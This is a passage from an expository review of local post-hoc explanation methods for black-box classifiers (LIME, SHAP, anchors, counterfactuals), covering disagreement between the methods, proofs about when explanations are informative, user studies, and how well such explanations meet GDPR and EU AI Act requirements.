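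Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods measure associations, and that mistaking these for causal effects is a major source of misinterpretation. LIME is a partial exception because it sets b's inputs itself, so the altered inputs cause any change in b's output. But this is an effect inside the classifier. LIME's artificial applicants can have a job and no more income than before, while a real person who finds work will also earn more and may later buy a car. The weight for "has a job" therefore doesn't predict how b would treat the applicant after a year of employment, and it shows even less about whether the applicant would repay the loan.

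### Why different methods disagree

Practitioners often apply several explanation methods to the same decision. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most considered two explanations to disagree if the top features, their order or their signs differed. Nearly all thought that the numerical values were not comparable between methods.

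Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods that use the classifier's gradients. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negative rank correlations for several defendants, so one method tended to rank highly the features that the other ranked low. For a classifier of news texts, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same position. Random sampling is unlikely to be the main cause of this disagreement, because the researchers ran the methods until the results settled or used far more samples than usual.

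On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed on 95% of the top patches. This agreement offers limited reassurance because both methods used the same patches and could share the same errors. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) notes more generally that agreement between two methods does not establish that either is faithful.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) offers a reason for the disagreements. It shows that eight common methods all fit a linear model to b near x, but differ in which examples count as near and in whether the linear model has to match b's outputs or its slopes.

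| Method | Examples used | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | x with random features removed, weighted by closeness | outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | x with random features removed, with Shapley weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | x with one feature removed at a time | outputs |
| C-LIME | x plus random noise | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | x plus random noise | slopes |
| Plain gradient | x plus vanishingly small noise | slopes |
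| Integrated gradients | x multiplied by random factors between 0 and 1 | slopes |
| Gradient × input | x multiplied by factors just below 1 | slopes |

Two explanation methods can rank features differently even when both are exact. For the model b = 3x₁ + x₂ at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10, a gradient method ranks x₁ first because the slopes are 3 and 1. A removal method ranks x₂ first because setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3, while setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 10. The gradient method measures each feature's effect per unit, and the removal method measures how much each feature contributes to the current output.

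Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If a linear model fits b well in one neighbourhood, its error is at least d in some other neighbourhood, where d is the smallest worst-case error that any linear model could achieve over all inputs. For b(x) = x² between 0 and 2, the best straight line is off by up to 0.5, so d is 0.5. A line fitted closely around x = 1 is off by about 1 at x = 0. If b is linear, d is zero, so the theorem doesn't imply any error.

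The same problem affects tests of explanations. On a neural network that predicts countries' life expectancy, Han and colleagues altered the features each method ranked least important. Each group of methods did best on the kind of change it was designed for. The removal methods and the two methods that scale x did best when the test replaced features with zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when it added noise.

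Han and colleagues point out that LIME's surrogate takes binary codes while b takes the original inputs, so in their strict sense LIME doesn't approximate b for continuous data. They recommend methods that recover b exactly when b is itself a simple model of the surrogate's type. For continuous data, this favours C-LIME, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient.

Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind each. That seems right when the user hasn't specified a question. If a user asks which word's deletion would lower the spam probability most, there is a correct answer, and a few queries to the classifier will find it. Few users seem to ask anything that specific. When Krishna and colleagues showed 25 practitioners and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations,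 86% of the responses relied on arbitrary rules, such as a favourite method, or came from people who didn't know how to choose.

### When an explanation narrows the possibilities

An explanation can be true of b and still leave the reader knowing no more than before. "The software refused you because it refused you" is perfectly faithful. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give a formal test for this:

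1. Start with all the functions that b could be, given what one already knows, such as all decision trees of depth three or less.
2. Keep those that give the same output as b on x.
3. Of these, keep the ones that would also get the same explanation as b.
4. Compare the complexity of the sets left after steps 2 and 3. The explanation is informative if the second set is less complex.

They measure complexity by the Rademacher complexity, which shows how well a set of functions can fit pure chance. Draw n random cases x₁ to xₙ and toss a coin for each to give it a label σᵢ of +1 or −1. Then choose the function g in the set that best matches these labels. The complexity is the average, over many repetitions, of the best score

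(1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ)

A set with only one function has a complexity of 0, because on average the function is right as often as wrong when coin tosses decide the labels. For two cases, a set with only "always +1" and "always −1" has a complexity of 0.5, because half the time the two labels are the same and one function fits perfectly, and otherwise both functions score 0. With outputs between −1 and +1, a set that can match every possible labelling has the maximum complexity of 1.

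An explanation must rule out more than a few functions to be informative about the classifier. For example, a decision tree's output changes only at its thresholds, so its gradient at an input x is almost always zero. Learning that the gradient is zero excludes only the trees with a threshold exactly at x, and the remaining trees can fit random labels as well as the full set can.

**The proof for gradients.** Suppose one knows only that b is differentiable, with outputs between −1 and +1. The gradient at x is then uninformative:

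1. Take any function g that agrees with b at x, and any n random cases with random labels.
2. Draw a ball around x small enough to contain none of the n cases. This is almost always possible.
3. Near the centre of the ball, replace g with b. Leave g unchanged outside the ball, and join the two parts smoothly.

The new function has b's gradient at x and g's values on all n cases, so it matches the random labels exactly as well as g does. The explanation therefore doesn't reduce the complexity. The proof also works for functions that stay within a tiny distance of a straight line, since they can still wiggle near x.

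The result changes if b's gradient is known to be limited in size and to change slowly (bounded curvature). A limit on the gradient's size alone would not be enough. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, a straight-line prediction from x is off by at most β/2 times the squared distance. Suppose β = 1 and b's probability of refusal is 0.9 at x, where it falls by 0.5 per unit in some direction. At a distance of 0.1 in that direction, the probability must be within 0.005 of 0.85. At a distance of 1, it is only within 0.5 of 0.4, which excludes very little.

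Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other explanations.

| Explanation | Uninformative if b could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | size and rate of change of the gradient are bounded |
| Shapley values | a tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | a tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
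| Anchor with precision 1 | – | it covers some share of the cases |
| Some case with the other decision | a tree of any depth, or any differentiable function | the tree's depth is limited |
| The nearest case with the other decision | – | always, for trees and differentiable functions |

The two kinds of explanation that work even for very complex classifiers establish b's decision over a whole region. A perfect anchor guarantees the same decision for practically every case it covers. If the nearest successful application is three units away from an applicant's own, the bank refuses every application closer than that. Practical search methods don't guarantee finding the nearest case, so they provide only the weaker kind of counterfactual. LORE's counterfactual cases are also of this weaker kind, even when a query has confirmed them.

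Another remedy is to certify the explanation for a region. If the developer guarantees that, within a stated radius of x, the gradient changes by no more than a stated amount per unit of distance, the gradient becomes informative for any b of limited steepness. Stability tests, which repeat an explanation on a few noisy copies of x, don't provide this guarantee.

"Uninformative" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. If an anchor has a precision of 0.95, a randomly chosen applicant covered by the rule has a 95% chance of getting the same decision, which most people would call information. The anchor still counts as uninformative here because, for any finite list of applicants, a sufficiently deep tree could treat all of them as exceptions and still have a precision of 0.95. Every such tree counts equally under this definition, no matter how unlikely a bank would be to use it.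 A single confirmed counterfactual case also barely restricts b, but it may be all that a refused applicant wants.

The positive results also need care, because an explanation counts as informative if it reduces the complexity at all, so even an enormous β qualifies. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure the amount of information and that some accurate image classifiers have low curvature. Still, they conclude that one can't deduce anything tangible from current explanations unless the developer vouches that b is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. That seems too strong for someone with good reason to believe that b is fairly smooth, though that belief is then part of the evidence.

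### Wide neighbourhoods and guaranteed error bounds

Günther and colleagues treat LIME as an approximate gradient. This fits a version that adds small amounts of noise to x, and Garreau and von Luxburg cite a proof that LIME comes close to gradient methods when it doesn't divide the features into ranges. The default version for tabular data does divide them, and its weights compare averages of b over the whole range of the data. Changing b only inside a tiny ball around x would hardly affect those averages, so the proof doesn't directly apply to the default version.

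A different construction, which is not in the paper, leads to the same result. For any n random cases with random labels, we can build a function that equals b everywhere except in a spot around each case, where it takes that case's label. If the spots are small enough, LIME's averages stay the same to as many decimal places as it prints. The new function then gets the same explanation as b and the same output on x, but it fits every random label. A wide neighbourhood therefore doesn't make LIME informative in this sense if b could be arbitrarily complex.

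The weights can still be true as comparisons of averages. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. These terms fit default LIME on tabular data well, because the weights summarize predictions for a population of artificial applicants, and x may be an exception.

Measured fidelity also describes c's error, but again only on average. If c's mean squared error on fresh examples is 0.01, c can be off by 0.2 or more on up to a quarter of them, possibly including all the cases closest to x.

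A guaranteed bound would be much stronger. Suppose c were within 0.1 of b's probability at every point of a stated region. This would help in three ways:

- Where c gives a refusal probability of 0.3, b's must lie between 0.2 and 0.4, so b grants the loan if its threshold is 0.5.
- If c changes by more than 0.2 between two cases that differ in one feature, b must change too. The bound would thus turn the first claim, that c predicts b, into proof of the second, that b depends on the feature.
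- The explanation would be informative in the sense of Günther and colleagues, provided that random cases can fall in the region, because no function that satisfies the bound could match all random labels there.

It would not reveal how b computes its answers, so the third claim would remain open.

Queries alone can't establish such a bound, since b might change sharply between two queried points. The investigator also needs a limit on how fast b can change. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1, and b can change by at most 2 per unit and c by at most 1. With one feature, 101 evenly spaced queries put every point within 0.005 of a query, so the true maximum error exceeds the measured one by at most 0.015. With ten features, an equally fine grid would take about 10²⁰ queries. The developer can inspect b, and so is better placed to provide a guarantee.

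### Should one explain the black box at all?

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, one should build a model that people can read instead of explaining a black box. "Explanations must be wrong", Rudin writes, because a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. And if an explanatory model agrees with b 90% of the time, a user can't tell whether a given explanation is among the wrong 10%.

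The first argument applies to a surrogate of the whole classifier. A local surrogate can be exact in one region without replacing b elsewhere. Many neural networks, for example, are piecewise linear, so a linear surrogate could match the network perfectly within one piece. The second argument is harder to answer. The user can check whether c agrees with b on x, but agreement on one case does not show that c uses the same features as b.

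Rudin also disputes that black boxes are needed for accuracy. On structured data with meaningful features, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. Rudin describes a model that predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If staff mistyped 1% of the entries for those factors, about 73% of COMPAS forms would contain an error. Adding a surrogate to explain a black box gives users a second model to troubleshoot.

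Rudin concedes that readable models can take more computation and expertise, and that many organisations lack suitable analysts, but she considers the effort worthwhile when a flawed model could do serious harm. This seems persuasive for loans and criminal justice. There is less evidence for images and free text, where the raw inputs have no meaning to a reader and someone must first build features that do.

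*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that local explanations can complement an understanding of the whole model if researchers state their limits and test them. Human experts also justify decisions after the fact, and people don't reject all expert judgement for that reason. This comparison supports testing explanations, but it doesn't show that any particular one is accurate. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) defends their value in medicine, though it reports the charge that they offer mere "ersatz" understanding and cites a finding that some methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. Rudin's own examples partly support this view. In one, a neural network relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the equipment used rather than disease. Rudin thinks that even an explanation of the black box would have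 exposed the problem.

The most convincing reply is that some people lack access to the model, because Rudin's advice is for those who can choose it. A refused applicant has to deal with the model the bank uses. An interpretable model would not help the applicant if the bank kept it secret, and Rudin notes that COMPAS would apparently be interpretable if it weren't proprietary. Rudin considers a rule against black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would make companies report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Until such rules exist, people without access can only examine the system from outside.

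People who receive an explanation also can't assume that the classifier's owner is cooperating. An owner can make the explanations of a harmful classifier look harmless. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) concludes that such explanations don't serve their purpose when the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies whether a group of users or an outside auditor could check explanations by pooling many of them with their decisions and looking for inconsistencies, and proves upper and lower limits on the number of queries required. If each explanation covers only a small region, few users are likely to fall in the same one, so there is little to compare. An auditor who can query the classifier freely can test for dependence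 on age without the owner's explanations, by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in age.

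## How people use the explanations, and what the law asks of them

A faithful explanation helps only if the reader draws the right conclusion from it. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME with people in three experiments, each using a classifier with a known fault.

### LIME's three experiments

The first two experiments used newsgroup posts on Christianity and atheism, in which classifiers learn to use irrelevant words such as "Posting". Ribeiro and colleagues trained one classifier on the original posts and another on a version from which they had removed many of these words by hand. To test both classifiers on other text, they collected 819 web pages on each subject.

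| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who looked only at the accuracy on newsgroup posts would choose the wrong classifier. In the first experiment, workers on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk saw both classifiers' explanations for six posts side by side, with six words in each explanation. They then chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. The experiment had four versions with 100 workers each. The explanations came either from LIME or from a simpler method that removes the most influential words one by one. The posts were either random or chosen by submodular pick, which adds one post at a time, always the one whose explanation covers the most important words not yet covered.

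Workers were good at finding the better classifier in all four versions, and did best with LIME and submodular pick. The experiment had no comparison group that chose without explanations, but guessing would be right half the time, so the explanations clearly helped. The experiment doesn't show whether a plain list of each classifier's most influential words would have worked as well.

In the second experiment, workers tried to improve the worse classifier by deleting words. Each worker saw ten posts with ten words each and marked the words that the classifier should ignore. The first ten workers produced ten retrained classifiers, five new workers cleaned each of those, and a third round brought the number to 250. The workers didn't know that the web pages existed, but their deletions raised the average accuracy on them. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work. Workers using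 submodular pick deleted about 200 words, 174 of which were chosen by at least half of the workers. This experiment also lacked a comparison group. People who saw only a list of the most frequent words might also have deleted "Posting" and "Host".

For the third experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it distinguished the animals. Then they saw LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions and answered the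 same questions again.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

These are large changes, but no control group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. Some students might have changed their answers anyway, because the two errors already pointed to the snow, 12 students had noticed it unaided, and being asked the same question twice can make people reconsider. The experiment also didn't test a good classifier, and trust in one might have fallen just as far if explanations simply make people more suspicious.

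### Predicting what the classifier will do

A stricter test is whether people can predict the classifier's output on cases they haven't seen. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 undergraduates and five methods, including LIME and Anchors. In one version, the students studied 16 cases with the classifier's predictions and then predicted its output on new cases. They then studied the same 16 with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the other version, they predicted the output for altered copies of cases, before and after seeing explanations of the originals. The classifier was wrong on half of the cases, so students could not do well just by giving the true answer.

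On census data, LIME raised the students' accuracy from an average of 70.7% by 11.25 percentage points (95% interval ±8.8). On film reviews, the gain was 0.99 points, indistinguishable from zero. Anchors gave gains of 5.0 and 1.7 points, neither significant.

LIME's gain on census data was the only significant result among the ten combinations of method and data. It is based on 179 responses, probably from about four students. If none of the methods had any effect, at least one of ten independent comparisons would still be this extreme about 13% of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak. The students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped them.

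LIME did no better in a larger study of text. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) recruited 173 crowd workers, about 25 per group. Most groups worked with BERT, a neural network that tells genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with 90% accuracy, compared with about 60% for people. The workers guessed the model's output, then edited the review to lower the model's confidence, watching the output change as they typed. They practised on 20 reviews with highlighted words and took the test on ten without highlights.

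| Explanation during practice | Correct guesses | Test reviews whose class the worker changed | Average fall in confidence in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Global linear surrogate | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| Global linear surrogate with a list of its strongest words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

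No explanation significantly improved the guesses. In the editing test, only the last group did clearly better than the group without explanations, and LIME's lower scores could be due to chance. That last group's highlights and word list came from a single linear surrogate. Arora and colleagues fitted it to BERT's answers on 13,700 other hotel reviews, and it agreed with BERT on 88% of them.

This result is awkward for local surrogates, which are meant to be more faithful near one case than a global surrogate can be. Part of the difference may come from the form of the explanation. A list of strong words gives people words to add to a review, whereas LIME can only highlight words already in it. The workers did pay attention to LIME. When they began by replacing a word, they picked one from the top fifth of its highlights 67% of the time. But edits to these words lowered BERT's confidence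 less than edits to the words that the global surrogate highlighted.

People also seem to overestimate how well they understand LIME. In a pilot study by Sokol and Flach, all participants found LIME easy or very easy to use, but they answered 25% more questions correctly with a LIMEtree surrogate than with LIME. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) found no correlation between LIME users' confidence and their scores.

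Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, looked more closely at how such misunderstandings arise. They interviewed nine people about a neural network's decisions on credit card limits, explained with SHAP values and two other methods. Participants generally understood what an explanation stated, but when they wanted information it didn't contain, they often made up an answer without noticing. For example, a reader may see that a feature counted against the applicant and conclude that the applicant should increase it. Neither LIME's weights nor Shapley values support this conclusion, because they don't show which direction of change would help.

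Offering participants more explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably correct these errors. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that points out which conclusions the current explanation can't support before providing another explanation. In an online study with 316 people, this chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to recognise unsupported conclusions.

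### Finding unknown faults and rejecting bad advice

The students in the husky experiment were looking for a fault that anyone can see in a photograph. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations also reveal faults that people don't expect. Its 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier. Some of the classifiers relied on an irrelevant signal in the training images, and only one of the two groups of participants was warned about such signals. The study tested three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad, a ranking of training images by influence, and TCAV, which measures how strongly a network depends on a concept the user names. It did not test LIME.

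Without a warning, the median rating of the faulty classifiers was 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 with none. The explanations raised some doubt but did not lead people to reject the classifiers. The ranking of training images also lowered the rating of sound classifiers to 3. Only participants who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty classifiers, with a median of 2. In separate tests on X-rays, SmoothGrad and similar methods highlighted a hospital tag even when the network did not use it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm a visible fault that someone already suspects. This fits the husky experiment, in which nearly half of the students suspected the snow from the start.

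A person who works with a classifier should follow its advice when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Three experiments from 2026 suggest that explanations do little for this ability:

- **Right and wrong advice.** In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right on 75% of trials. Participants correctly followed or overruled it on 61.8% of trials with the advice alone and on 63.9% with explanations. The best version of the interface reached 66.9%, mainly because people followed the advice more often. Someone who always followed it would have scored 75%.
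- **Explanations by language models.** The statistics in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) imply about 320 participants. The type of explanation affected how often they followed the AI's predictions (p = .03) but not how often they were right (p = .44).
- **When the AI is wrong.** In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants whom the AI had misinformed were right 33.67% of the time before they saw the explanation and 33.67% of the time afterwards.

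Irrelevant detail can persuade people. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, showed 83 participants a classifier that predicts that every Black man will fail the bar exam and that everyone else will pass. Participants who saw the most background information agreed with the classifier 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. The information was accurate but did not describe how the classifier decides, and no participant fully worked that out. The study did not test surrogates, but a neat chart of feature weights could have the same effect whether or not it matches the classifier.

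Explanations sometimes improve decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two earlier experiments and found that all three kinds of explanation tested helped people spot deceptive texts, but that explanations hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative. It attributes the weak result to the explanations telling people little they didn't already know. Most readers can already recognise a positive review, but few know which words indicate a fake one.

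### A test on lung scans

Doctors are among the intended users of these methods. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, recommend LIME and SHAP to clinical researchers who want to know why a model made its prediction for a particular patient. They warn that the explanations describe associations the model has learned, not causes of disease.

Poudel and Veksler (2026), in *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, applied LIME to three neural networks that detect lung cancer in CT scans. The networks had different designs but the same training data, from a public collection of 1,190 scans. Their accuracies were 98.6%, 97.9% and 93.8%, and their predicted probabilities correlated at about 0.99. For each prediction, LIME used 1,000 perturbed examples to give each image patch a weight, with the same patches for all three networks. These weights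 correlated at only 0.22 to 0.25 between networks. The highlighted patches lay mostly inside the lungs when a network was right and mostly outside them when it was wrong.

If this pattern holds, a doctor could distrust any prediction whose explanation points to the chest wall. But the evidence is thin. Only about a tenth of the scans were used for testing, so the three networks together can have made only about a dozen errors. Poudel and Veksler report no check by radiologists, no comparison with lung outlines and no measure of how well the surrogates fitted.

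The low correlations are also hard to interpret. Poudel and Veksler take them to mean that the networks reach the same diagnosis by different visual reasoning. But LIME's weights for photographs can vary considerably between runs on a single network, and the study doesn't report the correlation between two runs on the same network. If it were also about 0.25, the networks might not differ. Even a real difference wouldn't mean the reasons were wrong, since two networks could rely on different parts of the same tumour. A more direct test would be to blank out everything outside the lungs and see whether the diagnosis changes.

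### What European law asks for

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month after Dun & Bradstreet Austria ran an automated credit check. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), CK's credit score was actually good. The CJEU's press release says that an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not explaining the check, and that the court responsible for enforcing this decision asked the CJEU what the company had to do in practice.

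The ruling in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* requires the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data to reach the specific result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, as quoted by datenschutz notizen. The customer must also be able to understand which personal data the company used, as the Maltese data protection authority (IDPC) repeats in its notice. The company must explain the result but need not disclose the algorithm itself, according to the Data Protection Hub's summary. The Court also suggests that it may be enough to tell the customer to what extent different data would have led to a different result. If the company believes that the information contains a trade secret, it must turn to an authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests, according to MLex.

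Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right, which covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk AI system, such as one that assesses creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

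An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, the National Law Review reports. The date for systems in this category moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so whether its date also moved is debatable. But the right it grants depends on a system being classified as high-risk, so 2 December 2027 seems the safer date to assume. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, which were still being negotiated when the AI amendment entered into force, according to the law firm White & Case.

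### Would a local surrogate satisfy the law?

The table compares each demand with what a surrogate can provide. The Court suggested, but did not require, stating what change would have altered the result.

| Demand | Weights of a linear surrogate | Rules of a surrogate tree |
|---|---|---|
| Which personal data the company used (GDPR) | Not reliably | Not reliably |
| The procedure and principles actually applied (GDPR) | No | No |
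| How the data led to this result (GDPR) | Partly | Partly |
| What change would have altered the result (GDPR) | No | Yes, if a query to b confirms it |
| A concise and intelligible form (GDPR) | Concise, but easy to misread | Usually |
| The system's role in the procedure (AI Act) | No | No |
| The main elements of the decision (AI Act) | Partly | Partly |

A surrogate can leave out a feature that the black box uses or replace it with a correlated one. A company can list the data its own software receives without using a surrogate.

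A surrogate can't establish which procedure a company actually applied, because programs with different procedures can give the same decisions. To meet a demand for the actual procedure, the company has to describe its own software. If the software is a large neural network, a complete description would be unintelligible, so some simplification is unavoidable. The company could perhaps describe in general terms how the network produces a score and add a surrogate's rule as an illustration.

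Rules and weights have the right form to explain the result in a particular case, since both link it to the applicant's details. They satisfy the demand for such an explanation only if they are also true of the black box. A counterfactual case is the easiest to check, since it takes only one query. A LIME weight can't be checked against a single decision, and it does not tell the applicant what would have changed the result.

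**The system's role.** Querying the classifier cannot reveal whether a bank employee reviewed the score or could have overruled it, because these are facts about the bank. The employee may also have considered things that the classifier never received, and these would also be among the main elements of the decision.

Researchers disagree about how far these methods can serve the law. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues argued in their 2018 survey that a right to explanation would have no practical effect without technology that can explain black boxes. Günther and colleagues cite Panigutti and colleagues (2023) as seeing a use for such explanations under the AI Act. But Günther and colleagues proved that local explanations can be uninformative about complex classifiers, and they find it hard to imagine that today's methods could be appropriate under the Act without additional guarantees.

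Their objection is strong against a bare list of weights but weaker against a confirmed counterfactual case, which is true however complex the classifier is and comes close to what the Court suggested. The conflict of interest that Bordt and colleagues describe is harder to remove, because a refused applicant can't tell whether the company picked the settings that gave the most harmless explanation. An authority or court that receives the protected information in a trade-secret dispute could compare the explanation with the software.
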